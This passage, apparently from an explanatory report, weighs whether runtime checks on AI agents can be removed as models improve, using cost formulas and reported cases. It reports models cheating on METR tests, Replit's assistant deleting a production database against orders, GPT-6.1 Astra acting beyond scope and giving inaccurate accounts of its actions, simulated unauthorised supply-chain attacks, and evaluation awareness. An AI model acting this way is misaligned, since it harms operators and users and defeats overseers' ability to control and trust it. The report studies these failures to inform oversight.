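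The models were also inconsistent. Given three attempts at each task, they completed 23% to 37% of tasks at least once, depending on the model, but only 10% to 29% all three times.

A smaller test in genetics supports relying on the model if the rules are clear. When the instructions set out the prerequisites and what should follow if these weren't met, three OpenAI models decided correctly in 62 of the 72 cases where they should have stopped. When the instructions gave only the numerical thresholds, the models' first-attempt score fell from 20 to 17 out of 24. The genetics tasks differed from the industrial ones in other ways, so the better result can't be attributed to the wording alone.

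A model can also break limits to finish a task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can handle. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. Counting them as successes would make the model look more capable because it ignored the rules.

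### A deleted database and a shelved model

Replit's assistant deleted a production database in 2025 despite clear instructions not to, so a better grasp of vague requests wouldn't have been enough to prevent it. Rabanser and colleagues think testing could have exposed the weakness before release, for example by rewording the ban on deletion and checking whether the assistant still obeyed. That is plausible, though nobody ran the test on that assistant. A database account without permission to delete production data would have prevented the loss with any model.

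OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is stronger evidence than the older Replit incident that newer models still need limits. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In tests, it sometimes went ahead without asking or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done more often than its predecessor did.

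Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a job is complete, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within scope. For example, if a tool returns "permission denied", a persistent assistant may look for another way to finish the job. That is useful if the cause is a mistyped file name, but dangerous if the restriction is deliberate.

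Even the earlier GPT-6 Astra had conflicting test results. In OpenAI's test, it never exceeded its authorised target, but the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be true because the tests present different situations. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. A 0% violation rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with other tools and tasks.

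In November 2026, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests in response to the new models' capabilities. OpenAI calls alignment its main form of prevention, but it still added outside limits as its models became more capable.

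### How total harm can grow while the model improves

Better average success doesn't ensure better consistency or milder failures, and an operator's total losses also depend on how it uses the model. The expected loss is

N × v × L

where N is the number of actions, v is the share that break the policy, and L is the average loss from each violation.

Suppose an airline's old assistant handles 10,000 refunds a month, succeeds 60% of the time, and breaks the policy in 1% of cases, losing $50 each time. The expected loss is $5,000 a month. A new model succeeds 85% of the time and breaks the policy in 0.2% of cases, so the airline gives it 100,000 refunds a month and raises its limits. The average violation now loses $500, and the expected loss rises to $100,000 a month. Wider use brings more benefits, so the higher total doesn't by itself mean the airline made a mistake. But the loss per refund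 has doubled from $0.50 to $1, even though the new model breaks the policy one-fifth as often. If the airline had switched models without raising the limits, the loss per refund would have fallen to $0.10.

Human review can hide unpredictable failures until the operator removes the review. Rabanser and colleagues note that an assistant that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, yet unacceptable when it acts alone.

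### Deciding which limits to remove

Some checks do stop being worthwhile as models improve. The earlier rule for deciding when to ask the user needs only an extra term for harmless actions that a check blocks. When violations are rare, a check is worth keeping if

v × q × L > f × B + c

where q is the share of violations it catches, f is its false positive rate, B is the cost of a wrong block and c is the cost of running it.

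Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. Each wrong block costs $2, and each review costs 1 cent. The judge pays for itself only if the model breaks the policy more than once in 250 actions when a violation costs $5, or more than once in 25,000 when a violation costs $500. If a new model cuts the violation rate from 1% to 0.1%, the operator can drop the judge for the $5 actions but should keep it for the $500 ones.

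As models improve, the strongest case is therefore for removing slow confirmations and judges from low-stakes, reversible actions. Removing a correct gate gains little, because it takes almost no resources to run and blocks no legitimate work. But the faulty baggage gate would do even more harm with a model that rarely makes baggage mistakes.

Operators also have to measure the violation rate v on their own tasks. An average from ordinary use is a poor reason to remove protection from payments or private data that attackers may target.

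### Testing successive models with and without checks

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to run several generations of models on the same tasks, with the same tools and written policy. Each model would do the tasks once without checks and once with a fixed set of gates, judges and confirmations. The tools would have to allow actions that the policy forbids, because tools that blocked them would hide any difference between the models. The tasks should include customers who lie or keep insisting, and obstacles that could lead a persistent assistant to work around a restriction.

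Existing tests cover parts of this question. Trajectory Labs compared models with and without checks, but only on planted instructions and with recent models. The airline gate experiment tested an older model and a newer one, and its gates still raised gpt-5.2's success by about 10 points. However, it measured only task success, not violation rates.

Researchers should publish the number of violations at each level of severity, how often they recur when a task is repeated, and how much legitimate work each check blocks. They would need about 4,700 independent conversations for each model in each condition to distinguish a violation rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Some of the tasks should stay secret so that developers can't train on them, and should resemble real use as closely as possible so that models are less likely to recognise the test.

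Operators could start removing checks if violations without checks fell with each generation until the checks prevented almost nothing, and the few remaining violations were mild. If violations became rarer but stayed just as severe, operators could remove checks only from actions where a violation would do little harm. If a more capable model stayed within its limits less reliably than its predecessor, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, operators would have to measure each release before relaxing any checks.
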